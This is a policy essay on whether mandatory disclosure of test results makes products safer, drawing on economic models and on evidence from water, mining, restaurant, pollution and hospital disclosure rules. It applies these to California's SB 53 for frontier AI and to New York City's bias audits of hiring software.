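Managers can learn from test results even if they are never published. An employer that calculates selection rates for the first time may discover that its software is rejecting good applicants, and replace it for that reason alone. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that better documentation of risk management can make frontier AI development both safer and cheaper. If so, companies should want to do much of this documentation anyway, and a legal duty would help mainly where managers had overlooked the benefit.

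### When a company would fix the hazard

A short calculation shows how strong this pressure has to be. Suppose a company has found a hazard and must publish it. Let q be the chance that outsiders react, L the company's loss if they do, and c the cost of fixing the hazard. If a fix would prevent the reaction and the company cares only about money, it fixes the hazard when

qL > c

Suppose fixing the hazard would cost the company $10 million, and a reaction to the published result would cost it $30 million. If the probability of that reaction, q, is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million, so the company publishes the result and leaves the hazard in place. If q is 0.5, the expected loss is $15 million, so the company pays for the fix. The fix becomes the less expensive choice when q exceeds one in three.

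The chance of a reaction, q, depends on all three conditions in the table. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that somebody with power over the company reads the report, a 0.5 chance that a reader understands it, and a 0.5 chance that one who understands it acts. Then q is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Guaranteeing that somebody reads the report would raise q only to 0.25, still too low to make the fix worth its cost. Guaranteeing that readers understand it would raise q to 0.4 and the expected loss to 12, which is enough.

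A fix may also benefit the company directly. If it saved 5 by improving the product, its net cost would be 5, and the company would make the fix even with q at 0.2. Managers who care about the people at risk might make it without outside pressure.

### Whether to run the test at all

The company also has to decide whether to test for the hazard. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the hazard exists. The test costs 1, and the company must publish what it finds. If it skips the test, it has a 5 percent chance of a fine of 20, for an expected cost of 1. Assume for now that outsiders react only if the company publishes a hazard, and not if it skips the test.

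| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from a published hazard | 6 | 15 |
| Cheapest response if the test finds one | Leave it, at an expected cost of 6 | Fix it, at a cost of 10 |
| Expected cost of testing | 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 | 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 |
| Expected cost of not testing | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 |
| Saving from not testing | 2.4 | 4 |

The company skips the test in both cases, but skipping it saves more when outsiders are more likely to react. The pressure that would make the company fix a known hazard also gives it a stronger reason not to test for hazards.

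A modest improvement in enforcement can lead the company to test without making the product safer. If the chance of a fine rises to 20 percent, the expected fine is 4. When q, the chance that outsiders react, is 0.2, the company tests and publishes the hazard but doesn't fix it. When q is 0.5, it still skips the test. It tests in both cases only if the chance of a fine exceeds 25 percent, and even then it fixes the hazard only when q is 0.5. The public therefore gets a safer product only if outsiders are likely to react and a fine is likely enough to make the company test.

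The company could also cheat by running the test and hiding the result if it is bad. If hiding a result carries the same 5 percent chance of a fine of 20, this costs 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, only slightly more than not testing. A company that expected to learn something useful from the test might well do this.

In California, where developers choose their own evaluations, there may be no fine for skipping a particular test unless the developer's framework promised it.

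These results depend heavily on how outsiders treat an untested product. Suppose they assume it carries the average risk and react in proportion. When q is 0.5, skipping the test costs 7 (0.4 × 15 = 6, plus the expected fine of 1) and testing costs 5, so the company tests. When q is 0.2, both choices cost 3.4. If outsiders assumed the worst about a company that published no results, the company would test in both cases.

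### Why silence can count as bad news

Economists have reason to expect buyers to assume the worst when a seller withholds information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie, but may be vague. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by revealing the true number.

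The same reasoning works with several sellers. Suppose three vendors of hiring software know that their tools have impact ratios of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4, and employers know these three numbers but not which tool has which. If all the vendors stay silent, employers expect a ratio of about 0.72 from each. The vendor with 0.95 gains by publishing. Employers then expect 0.6 from each of the other two, so the vendor with 0.8 publishes as well, and employers can work out that the last vendor's tool has a ratio of 0.4. Economists call this process unravelling.

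Milgrom reached the same result for a salesperson who may withhold test data but not falsify it. If buyers can detect that something is missing, the salesperson discloses everything that matters to the purchase. But if buyers can take in only a few results, the salesperson shows them the best ones. Sensible buyers then assume the other results are no better than the worst one they saw, but they don't learn how much worse they are. A system card with dozens of evaluations, or a short summary of them, creates a similar problem.

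If unravelling worked perfectly, a law against lying would be enough without a duty to disclose, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements would produce most of the disclosure. But Grossman assumes that sellers already know the quality of their products, that buyers know they know, and that anyone can check a seller's statement at no cost.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) models a seller who has to test a product to learn its quality and can choose whether to do so. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) summarises the result: the seller tests and reveals everything when disclosure is voluntary, but doesn't test at all when disclosure is mandatory.

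A law that forces sellers to publish any test result can discourage them from testing. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and a test costs 10. Buyers know that a seller who publishes no result hasn't tested, so they pay the average value of 50. A seller who tests receives 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 40 after paying for the test.

If disclosure is voluntary, buyers will not keep paying 50 to a seller who reports no test result. A seller could test in secret, then reveal a good result and get 100, or hide a bad one and still get 50. That averages 75, or 65 after paying for the test. Buyers realize this and suspect silent sellers of hiding bad results. Eventually they pay nothing to a silent seller, so sellers have to test to earn anything. A duty to disclose removes this suspicion, because a seller who reports no result is then assumed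 not to have tested.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reach a less extreme result by assuming that testing costs differ between companies. Under voluntary disclosure, some companies find testing too expensive, so a silent company may never have tested or may be hiding a bad result. Buyers cannot tell which, so they think less of a silent company's product without assuming the worst, and unravelling stops partway. More companies test than under mandatory disclosure, but those with the worst results conceal them. Either system can be better for the public, depending on whether the extra testing does more good than the concealment does harm.

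If companies are liable only for harm caused by their carelessness, the same trade-off remains. If they are liable for all the harm their products cause, buyers no longer need to worry about the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Prices then rise with the known risk.

This argument against AI disclosure laws is weaker than it may seem. Polinsky and Shavell say that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require companies to disclose what they find. But they doubt that regulators know enough to get testing rules right, citing a US rule that requires bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. SB 53 is more exposed to this problem because, unlike Local Law 144, it doesn't require a named calculation.

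Their analysis also leaves out the possibility that a company repairs its product after a bad result. In the earlier example, with q at 0.5 and outsiders assuming average risk, the company chose to test because a fix costing 10 could save it an expected loss of 15. An affordable fix gives a company a reason to look for the hazard even if it must publish what it finds.

*Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) studies a company that doesn't know what harm its supplier causes. An employer that buys hiring software from a vendor is in much the same position. The paper finds that the market learns most if the company can investigate in private and choose whether to publish the results. Local Law 144 takes the opposite approach by requiring both an audit and publication, so it needs enforcement to make up for the weaker incentive to investigate.

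### Which assumptions fail for AI

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling. One of them, that buyers will pay for any improvement in quality, may be the least realistic for frontier AI. A business that uses a model to write software gains little if the model is less likely to help somebody else attack a power grid. It may even prefer the more dangerous model, since a model that can find weaknesses in software is useful for fixing them.

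Developers may not know how dangerous their models are. A test can miss an ability that users later find, so a company that stays silent may be hiding a result, may not have tested, or may have tested badly. Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company does publish. They can run their own tests on a released model, but usually not on an internal version without the final safeguards.

A full account of the grid test could also help an attacker, which is why SB 53 allows redactions. The redactions may be justified, but they also give a company a respectable reason to disclose little. Buyers cannot safely assume that a redacted paragraph hides a bad result, because a careful company might have redacted it too.

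Some readers won't notice when a company leaves out a test result. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, find that a company is less likely to disclose a hazard when more of its customers are unaware that such a hazard could exist. Few people buying a chatbot subscription would think to look for a test of whether the model deceives its developer. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that unravelling can also fail when buyers must purchase whole units. An employer either adopts a hiring tool or doesn't, so a vendor may only need to make its tool look good enough to adopt.

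The prediction that companies will avoid testing also fits AI only partly. Frontier developers have to measure how well their models code in order to improve and sell them, and they learn a good deal from those measurements about how well the models can hack. They have much less commercial reason to test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. But skipping that test is risky, because outside researchers may find the problem after release, when it is harder to fix and the company looks careless.

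A developer that wanted to avoid bad news could also run an easier test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose what information to produce, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. It also finds that a regulator could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass, which SB 53 doesn't do.

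## What mandatory disclosure did in other industries

Economic theory doesn't settle whether requiring the publication of test results makes products safer. Governments in the United States have required it of restaurants, water suppliers, mines, factories and hospitals, and economists have measured the effects. Several found large improvements. But one group found that publication harmed very sick patients, and another has disputed the best-known success.

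Some of these results apply to AI less well than others, because some of the laws publicised breaches of limits that were already binding. A water supplier that reports too many bacteria has broken a drinking-water standard, and a regulator can act on that whether or not customers read the report. A developer that reports the grid result under California's SB 53 hasn't broken any limit in that law. A study of water reports therefore measures the effect of adding publicity to an enforceable limit, so it can't show the effect of publicity alone.

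Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose violations fall from 10 a year to 6 at suppliers under a new disclosure rule, and from 10 to 9 at similar suppliers outside it. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two falls, 4 − 1 = 3 fewer violations a year. This estimate is sound only if violations would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule.

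### Drinking water

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 let the federal government limit contaminants in the water that US suppliers deliver. In 1996 Congress also required each supplier to compile an annual report listing the contaminants it detected and any standards it violated. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail the report, those with 501 to 9,999 must publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and smaller ones need only provide it on request. The first reports covered 1998.

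Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that requiring larger suppliers to mail customers an annual water quality report cut those suppliers' total violations by 30 to 44 percent and their more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Before 1998, a large supplier in the state violated the Safe Drinking Water Act about once every two years.

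Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to 46,900 suppliers across the country, using data from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier above a size threshold with a similar one below it and compared how the two changed after 1998. The duty to publish a report cut health-related violations by about 0.039 per supplier per year, or 33 percent of the earlier average of 0.119. That is about 800 fewer violations a year across the roughly 21,000 suppliers large enough to have to publish.

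The effect was still present when the data ended in 2001. A test of the method repeated the analysis as if the duty had begun in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997. It showed no effect in any of those years, which supports the assumption that the two groups had followed the same trend before the duty began.

The two studies point to different reasons for the improvement. In a summary of the Massachusetts work, Bennear and Olmstead suggested that suppliers feared a political reaction from customers, who can hardly switch suppliers. But the national study found no clear extra effect from mailing the report, and suppliers responded similarly whatever the income or politics of the counties they served. Baker and colleagues therefore think it more likely that suppliers learned how to prevent violations. Suppliers already knew about the violations, because they had been reporting them to regulators for years.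 The annual report may have made managers pay more attention, but the study has no data on what managers did.

Customers may not have read the reports very closely. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, found that the reports had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use.

The national estimate has some weaknesses. Federal auditors found that states reported only about 76 percent of health-related violations to the national database. In one version of the analysis, the effect disappeared when the researchers left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, so larger suppliers may account for much of it. Some suppliers may also have changed how they sampled their water to avoid finding violations, a practice earlier research had detected.

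Even with these doubts, the water studies offer some of the best evidence that publication can change conduct. The closest AI equivalent to a water violation would be a developer's breach of its own published framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal. A dangerous capability disclosed in a report would not in itself be a violation, because no American law in force sets a maximum level of hacking skill the way the drinking-water rules do for arsenic.

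### Mine safety

In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia. Inspectors had cited the mine for safety violations more than 600 times in the previous year and a half, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. Congress responded with a provision in that year's financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act. Mining companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must now disclose in those reports their safety violations, the orders against them and deaths at their mines.

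The federal mine regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, was already publishing these records on its website, so the new rule changed only where the information appeared, not its content. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with those whose owners do not.

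Citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the university where most of the researchers worked. Productivity fell by 0.9 percent, so the companies seem to have achieved some of the improvement by working more slowly. The sample included 151 owners that file with the SEC. Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, so a mine could not look safer merely because inspectors spent less time there.

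Investors appear to have driven the change. When an inspector finds an especially serious hazard and issues an imminent danger order, the company must report it to the SEC in a separate filing. The median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when an order appeared in such a filing than when it appeared only on the regulator's website. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much.

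Mining companies report their own injuries, so part of the 13 percent drop in injuries could reflect less reporting. But inspectors write the citations, and those fell by a similar amount. A harder objection is that the explosion changed how inspectors and managers behaved throughout the industry. The comparison removes this effect only if it was equally strong at both kinds of mine.

An imminent danger order requires the mine operator to withdraw miners from the area until the danger has passed. Mining thus already had a duty to respond, and investors were reacting to official evidence that a company had triggered it. AI developers publish their transparency reports on their own websites, where investors may overlook them as they overlooked the mine regulator's data. Moving AI test results into financial filings might make investors pay attention, but the mining evidence doesn't show how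 they would react to a result that breaks no rule.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. By mid-January 1998 the county was issuing a grade card at every restaurant inspection: A for a score of at least 90 out of 100, B for 80 to 89, C for 70 to 79, and just the numerical score for anything lower. By the end of 1998 most cities in the county required restaurants to display the card.

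The county could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation, but a restaurant that scored 75 could stay open. So for most restaurants, the card gave customers new information but left the legal requirements the same.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. Mandatory display of hygiene grade cards raised hygiene scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no measurable effect on its revenue. With mandatory cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent (nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant) at restaurants with an A, rose by 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest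 of California.

That last number made restaurant grades the standard example of successful disclosure. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the number in 61 percent of the local debates they examined over adopting such grades. They then collected hospital records back to 1983 and salmonella reports back to 1964, and concluded that the grades probably had nothing to do with the fall.

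The hospital data in the original study began in 1995, when salmonella was already declining after a surge across Southern California. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. In 1998, the first year of the grades, reported salmonella fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles County and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

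Ho and colleagues also ran the original model as if the other counties of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its grading rules. The estimated "effect" was nearly the same there as in Los Angeles. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state had made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

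Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, stood by their conclusion. They confirmed that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The outbreak explains why the decline started before the grades existed and was steeper in Orange County than in Los Angeles, which their suggestion would also have to explain.

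The loss of the health result also weakens the evidence from the scores. Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to argue that the improvement in hygiene was real, but inspectors may have become more generous once a B could cost a restaurant money. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue. However, *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) had already examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, it found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

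There is better evidence that customers respond to a visible grade. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. When Yelp posted hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants with a warning became less likely to receive a second one.

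### Toxic releases

The Toxics Release Inventory is closer to a rule that requires only disclosure. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. Most of these releases are legal. Other laws limit some of the same chemicals, but the inventory doesn't require a factory to cut its releases, however large they are.

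Releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by nearly half in about a decade. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, estimated that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most went on to reduce their reported releases by more than others in their industries.

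Actual pollution may have fallen by much less. The law lets factories estimate their releases, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure without lowering pollution. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, traced some of the largest reported reductions to accounting changes, such as reclassifying recycling as part of the production process. Factories also drop out of the inventory when their use of a chemical falls below the reporting threshold, though they may pollute almost as much as before. Bennear, a co-author of both water studies, calculated in 2008 that these dropouts could explain up to 40 percent of the reported fall in Massachusetts.

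*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' reported emissions with readings from government air monitors. The reported falls did not always match falls in the measured concentrations. For lead and nitric acid, the digits in the companies' figures also did not follow the pattern that accurate measurements would normally produce.

Researchers cannot reliably separate the inventory's effect from other influences, because it applied to the whole country at once and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Some of the reduction was probably real, and the share-price studies suggest that publicity caused part of it, but nobody knows how much.

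Of all these laws, the inventory most resembles SB 53 in that companies do the measuring and any response is left to others. Its history is a reason to distrust improvements in self-reported figures. Researchers could check the factories' reports against readings from air monitors. They can test a released AI model, but they have no comparable way to measure what happens inside a developer's laboratory.

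### Hospital report cards

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Neither scheme set a death rate at which a surgeon had to stop operating.

A surgeon can improve such a score by turning away very sick patients, without operating any better. Suppose a surgeon treats 80 routine patients, of whom 2 percent die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10 percent die. The overall death rate is (1.6 + 2) ÷ 100, or 3.6 percent. If the surgeon turns away 15 of the very sick patients, the rate falls to (1.6 + 0.5) ÷ 85, or about 2.5 percent. Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows things that the state's records leave out.

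Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, examined whether report cards led surgeons to choose healthier patients. They used records of about 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients between 1987 and 1994, as well as records of elderly bypass patients, and measured how ill patients had been by their hospital use in the previous year. After the report cards, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were 3.7 to 5.3 percent less ill by this measure, relative to those in other states. Surgeons had shifted towards healthier people, since heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change.

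The report cards also did some good, because more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. But patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse overall. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4 percent, and their rate of second heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 percent. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among them, but another did not. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

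Surgeons gave a similar account in a 1996 survey that the paper cites. Sixty-three percent of cardiac surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with a dramatic fall in deaths, but they included only patients who received the operation, so they could not show what happened to those whom surgeons had turned away.

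Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality of Care?*, studied Pennsylvania in the early 1990s, when hospitals knew that report cards were coming but patients could not yet see them. They found no sign that surgeons were choosing healthier patients, and no improvement in care. This suggests that the prospect of a report card was not enough to make surgeons select patients, though it does not rule out selection after publication, when a bad score could cost a surgeon business.

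Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found that poorly rated and unrated surgeons in Pennsylvania lost patients, while highly rated surgeons gained none. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found that when surgeons received new information about their performance, their own desire to do well produced a response four times as large as the profit motive did. People who want to do well may fix a hazard even when outside pressure is too weak to make fixing it profitable. AI developers employ engineers and safety researchers who also take pride in their work, and a published comparison with other companies might motivate them in the same way.

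### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, is the closest legal parallel to a rule that requires testing and disclosure but no response to the results. Before a US federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives. The act does not forbid the agency to go ahead even if the likely effects are terrible.

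The Supreme Court confirmed this reading in 1989 in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. The US Forest Service had decided to issue a permit for a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. Its impact statement discussed harm to air quality and to a herd of mule deer, and listed ways to reduce the harm. Opponents argued that the agency needed a complete plan for reducing the harm before it could approve the resort, and an appeals court agreed.

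The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It wrote that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could have approved the resort after preparing a proper statement, even if it expected the entire herd to be lost. The court added that other laws may impose duties to protect the environment. Similarly, a discrimination law may apply to an employer whose hiring audit finds a low impact ratio.

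The court also said that the procedure was almost certain to affect agencies' decisions. The evidence for this is mostly case histories and interviews. In 1992, Energy Secretary James Watkins told Congress that the process had kept his department from committing to the wrong technology for producing tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. *Making Bureaucracies Think* (Taylor, 1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, argued that the statements changed the agencies from inside, because the agencies had to hire environmental specialists, who then had allies among outside critics.

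The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the act, gave a less favourable account in a 1997 review. It reported complaints that agencies sometimes made decisions before consulting the public and produced documents too long and technical for most people to use. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office found little data on the costs and benefits of the analyses. Researchers also lack an obvious comparison group, because the act covers every federal agency. No study of the statements is as well designed as the water or mine studies.

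The best-documented change in projects is a side effect of agencies trying to avoid a full impact statement. An agency can skip the statement if it shows in a shorter assessment that a project will have no significant effect, so it may redesign the project to qualify, for example by moving a road away from a wetland. *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (Karkkainen, 2002) describes this as one of the act's main practical benefits. Because a full statement is expensive, requiring one penalizes harmful projects. An AI rule could do the same by requiring much more documentation for models above a capability threshold, although a developer might respond by testing less thoroughly near the threshold.

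Impact statements have more force than the transparency reports California requires under SB 53, for two reasons. An agency must publish a draft, answer the public's comments and finish the statement before it decides, while a developer may publish its report on the day it releases the model. Opponents of a federal project can also sue over an inadequate statement, and a delay of several years may end the project. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties.

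But the threat of a lawsuit gives agencies a reason to write environmental impact statements for judges. The statement for a proposed railway in Utah ran to more than 3,600 pages, and an appeals court still found it inadequate. In 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* and told judges to give agencies substantial deference, which makes it harder for opponents to stop a project by challenging flaws in its statement.

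### The conditions for effective disclosure

Disclosure seems to work best when readers get simple scores they can compare, when they have a choice to make, when somebody repeats the same measurement, and when a bad result can lead to a sanction. These laws are too few to show which condition matters most, and the cases do not fit the conditions perfectly.

| Rule | Simple, comparable score | Audience with a choice | Repeated measurement | Sanction behind a bad result |
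|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water reports | Partly: violations of common limits | Hardly any | Yes | Yes |
| Mine-safety records | Yes: citations and injuries | Yes: investors | Yes | Yes |
| Restaurant grades | Yes: a letter | Yes: diners | Yes, about twice a year | Only for very low scores |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Partly: weight of each chemical, not danger | Partly: investors and neighbours | Yes, but often estimates | None in the inventory law |
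| Hospital report cards | Yes: death rates | Partly: patients and referring doctors | Yes | No fixed limit |
| Environmental impact statements | No | Partly: the agency, and opponents who can sue | No | Only for a faulty statement |
| Frontier AI under SB 53 | No | Partly: customers, investors and staff | New reports, but often new tests | Only through the company's own framework |

Leslie said the restaurant cards succeeded because people could understand them easily and saw them before deciding whether to go in, according to UCLA, where he later taught. Frontier AI has nothing similar for severe risks, because each developer picks its own tests and thresholds.

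A single grade would be easier to read, but it could do harm if companies could improve it with little effort. In a 2005 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Leslie warned that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the grade used the wrong criteria. Death rates for bypass surgery were simple and comparable, but some surgeons improved theirs by avoiding the patients who most needed help. A useful AI score would have to be hard to improve without making the model safer, and nobody has yet devised one for catastrophic risk.

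A business can switch frontier AI models far more easily than a household can change its water supplier. But that choice won't necessarily protect the people at risk, who are mostly not customers. The water studies also suggest that disclosure can work even when customers have no choice, if publication makes managers pay attention. For frontier AI, the more promising audiences for disclosure may be investors, as in mining, and the developer's own staff, as in surgery.

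Los Angeles inspectors scored restaurants about twice a year with much the same checklist, but changes to the checklist still nearly hid the effect of the grades. One revision in July 1997 raised scores by about 8 points, almost twice as much as mandatory display of the grades did, and Jin and Leslie had to separate the two effects. SB 53 requires a new report for each new or substantially modified model, but the developer may use different tests each time, often with good reason, because the old tests become too easy for newer models. Readers then can't tell whether the model became more dangerous or the test became harder.

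The clearest improvements came in water and mining, where a published failure was also a breach of the law and could be sanctioned. California's AI rules require publication but set no legal limits on the results. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model, but it must first decide whether the risk is too high, whereas a water inspector can compare a laboratory result with a legal limit.

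## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023, and two groups of researchers have since collected the audits that employers published. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no public register of bias audits, so these two collections supply most of the evidence on what employers did.

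### How an employer decides whether its tool counts

DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, considers a tool covered if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, if it helps an employer make employment decisions, and if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Plenty of software that scores or ranks applicants meets the first two conditions, so most of the argument is about the third.

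Under DCWP's rules, the law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement.

Suppose a bank and a retailer buy the same résumé-scoring software, and both choose whom to interview by combining its score with years of experience and a recruiter's rating. The bank needs an audit because it gives the score more weight (40 percent) than either of the other criteria (30 percent each). The retailer doesn't need one because it weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the recruiter. If the software is biased, the bias could affect applicants to both companies, but only the bank would have to measure it.

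People outside the two companies can't see these weights. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law offers no formal way to challenge the decision. Some employers may also misread the definition. Ben Fichter, whose firm had audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said that many employers considered themselves exempt because their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making", according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). But a tool doesn't have to replace people entirely to be covered, and the law covers the bank even though its recruiter still has a say.

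DCWP first proposed a rule that would have covered most automated hiring tools, then narrowed it in the final version. Gerchick and colleagues cite Groves and colleagues, who analyzed the public comments and found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of covered tools.

An employer can also avoid the law by changing how it hires. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (September 2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told Wright's team that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The law changed these employers' conduct, but they were reacting to the duty to measure and publish, not to a bad result.

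### Why a missing audit proves little

An employer that decides the law doesn't apply has no duty to tell anyone. A job seeker who finds no audit on its website therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or was never required to publish one. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance.

They list seven possible explanations for finding no audit or notice on an employer's website. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have commissioned an audit and chosen not to post it. It may have sent applicants the required notice by email or post, which the law allows, or it may have put the documents where few people would look. Some of these employers are complying and others are not, so a failed search doesn't show whether a particular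 employer has broken the law.

The researchers also emailed employers in the study, with help from Consumer Reports, and received 26 replies. Twenty-three said that the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but the researchers could not check.

A posted audit doesn't prove that the law covers the tool. One employer published a bias audit beneath a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover its tool. The count of posted audits therefore includes some from cautious employers like this one and omits those from employers that hide their results. Nobody knows how many employers should have published, so nobody can calculate the compliance rate.

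Null compliance also weakens the economic argument that people can treat silence as bad news. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has a box of apples, so they can infer from the seller's silence that the box is empty. A job seeker doesn't know whether a silent employer has a hiring tool, so it would be unreasonable to assume the worst about every company without an audit.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

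Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio, which is 0.5/0.5 = 1.0 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

That result is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have used since the 1970s. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. The rule doesn't define discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it, but employers and their lawyers know it well.

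Suppose another 20 people apply without stating their sex. DCWP does not let auditors guess it from names or infer it with software. The auditor reports 20 applicants of unknown sex and leaves them out of the ratios, so the published ratio for women is still 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues use a simple formula to find how far the missing information could move such a figure. They assume that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. If x is the number of unknown applicants, that group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

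selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

The women's rate is lowest if all 20 unknown applicants are women and the software rejected them all, which gives 40/120, or about 0.33. It is highest if all 20 are women and the software advanced them all, which gives 60/120, or 0.5. Dividing these rates by the men's rate of 0.5 gives a possible impact ratio from 0.67 to 1.0. The published 0.8 is therefore consistent with either a clear breach of the four-fifths rule or no difference between men and women.

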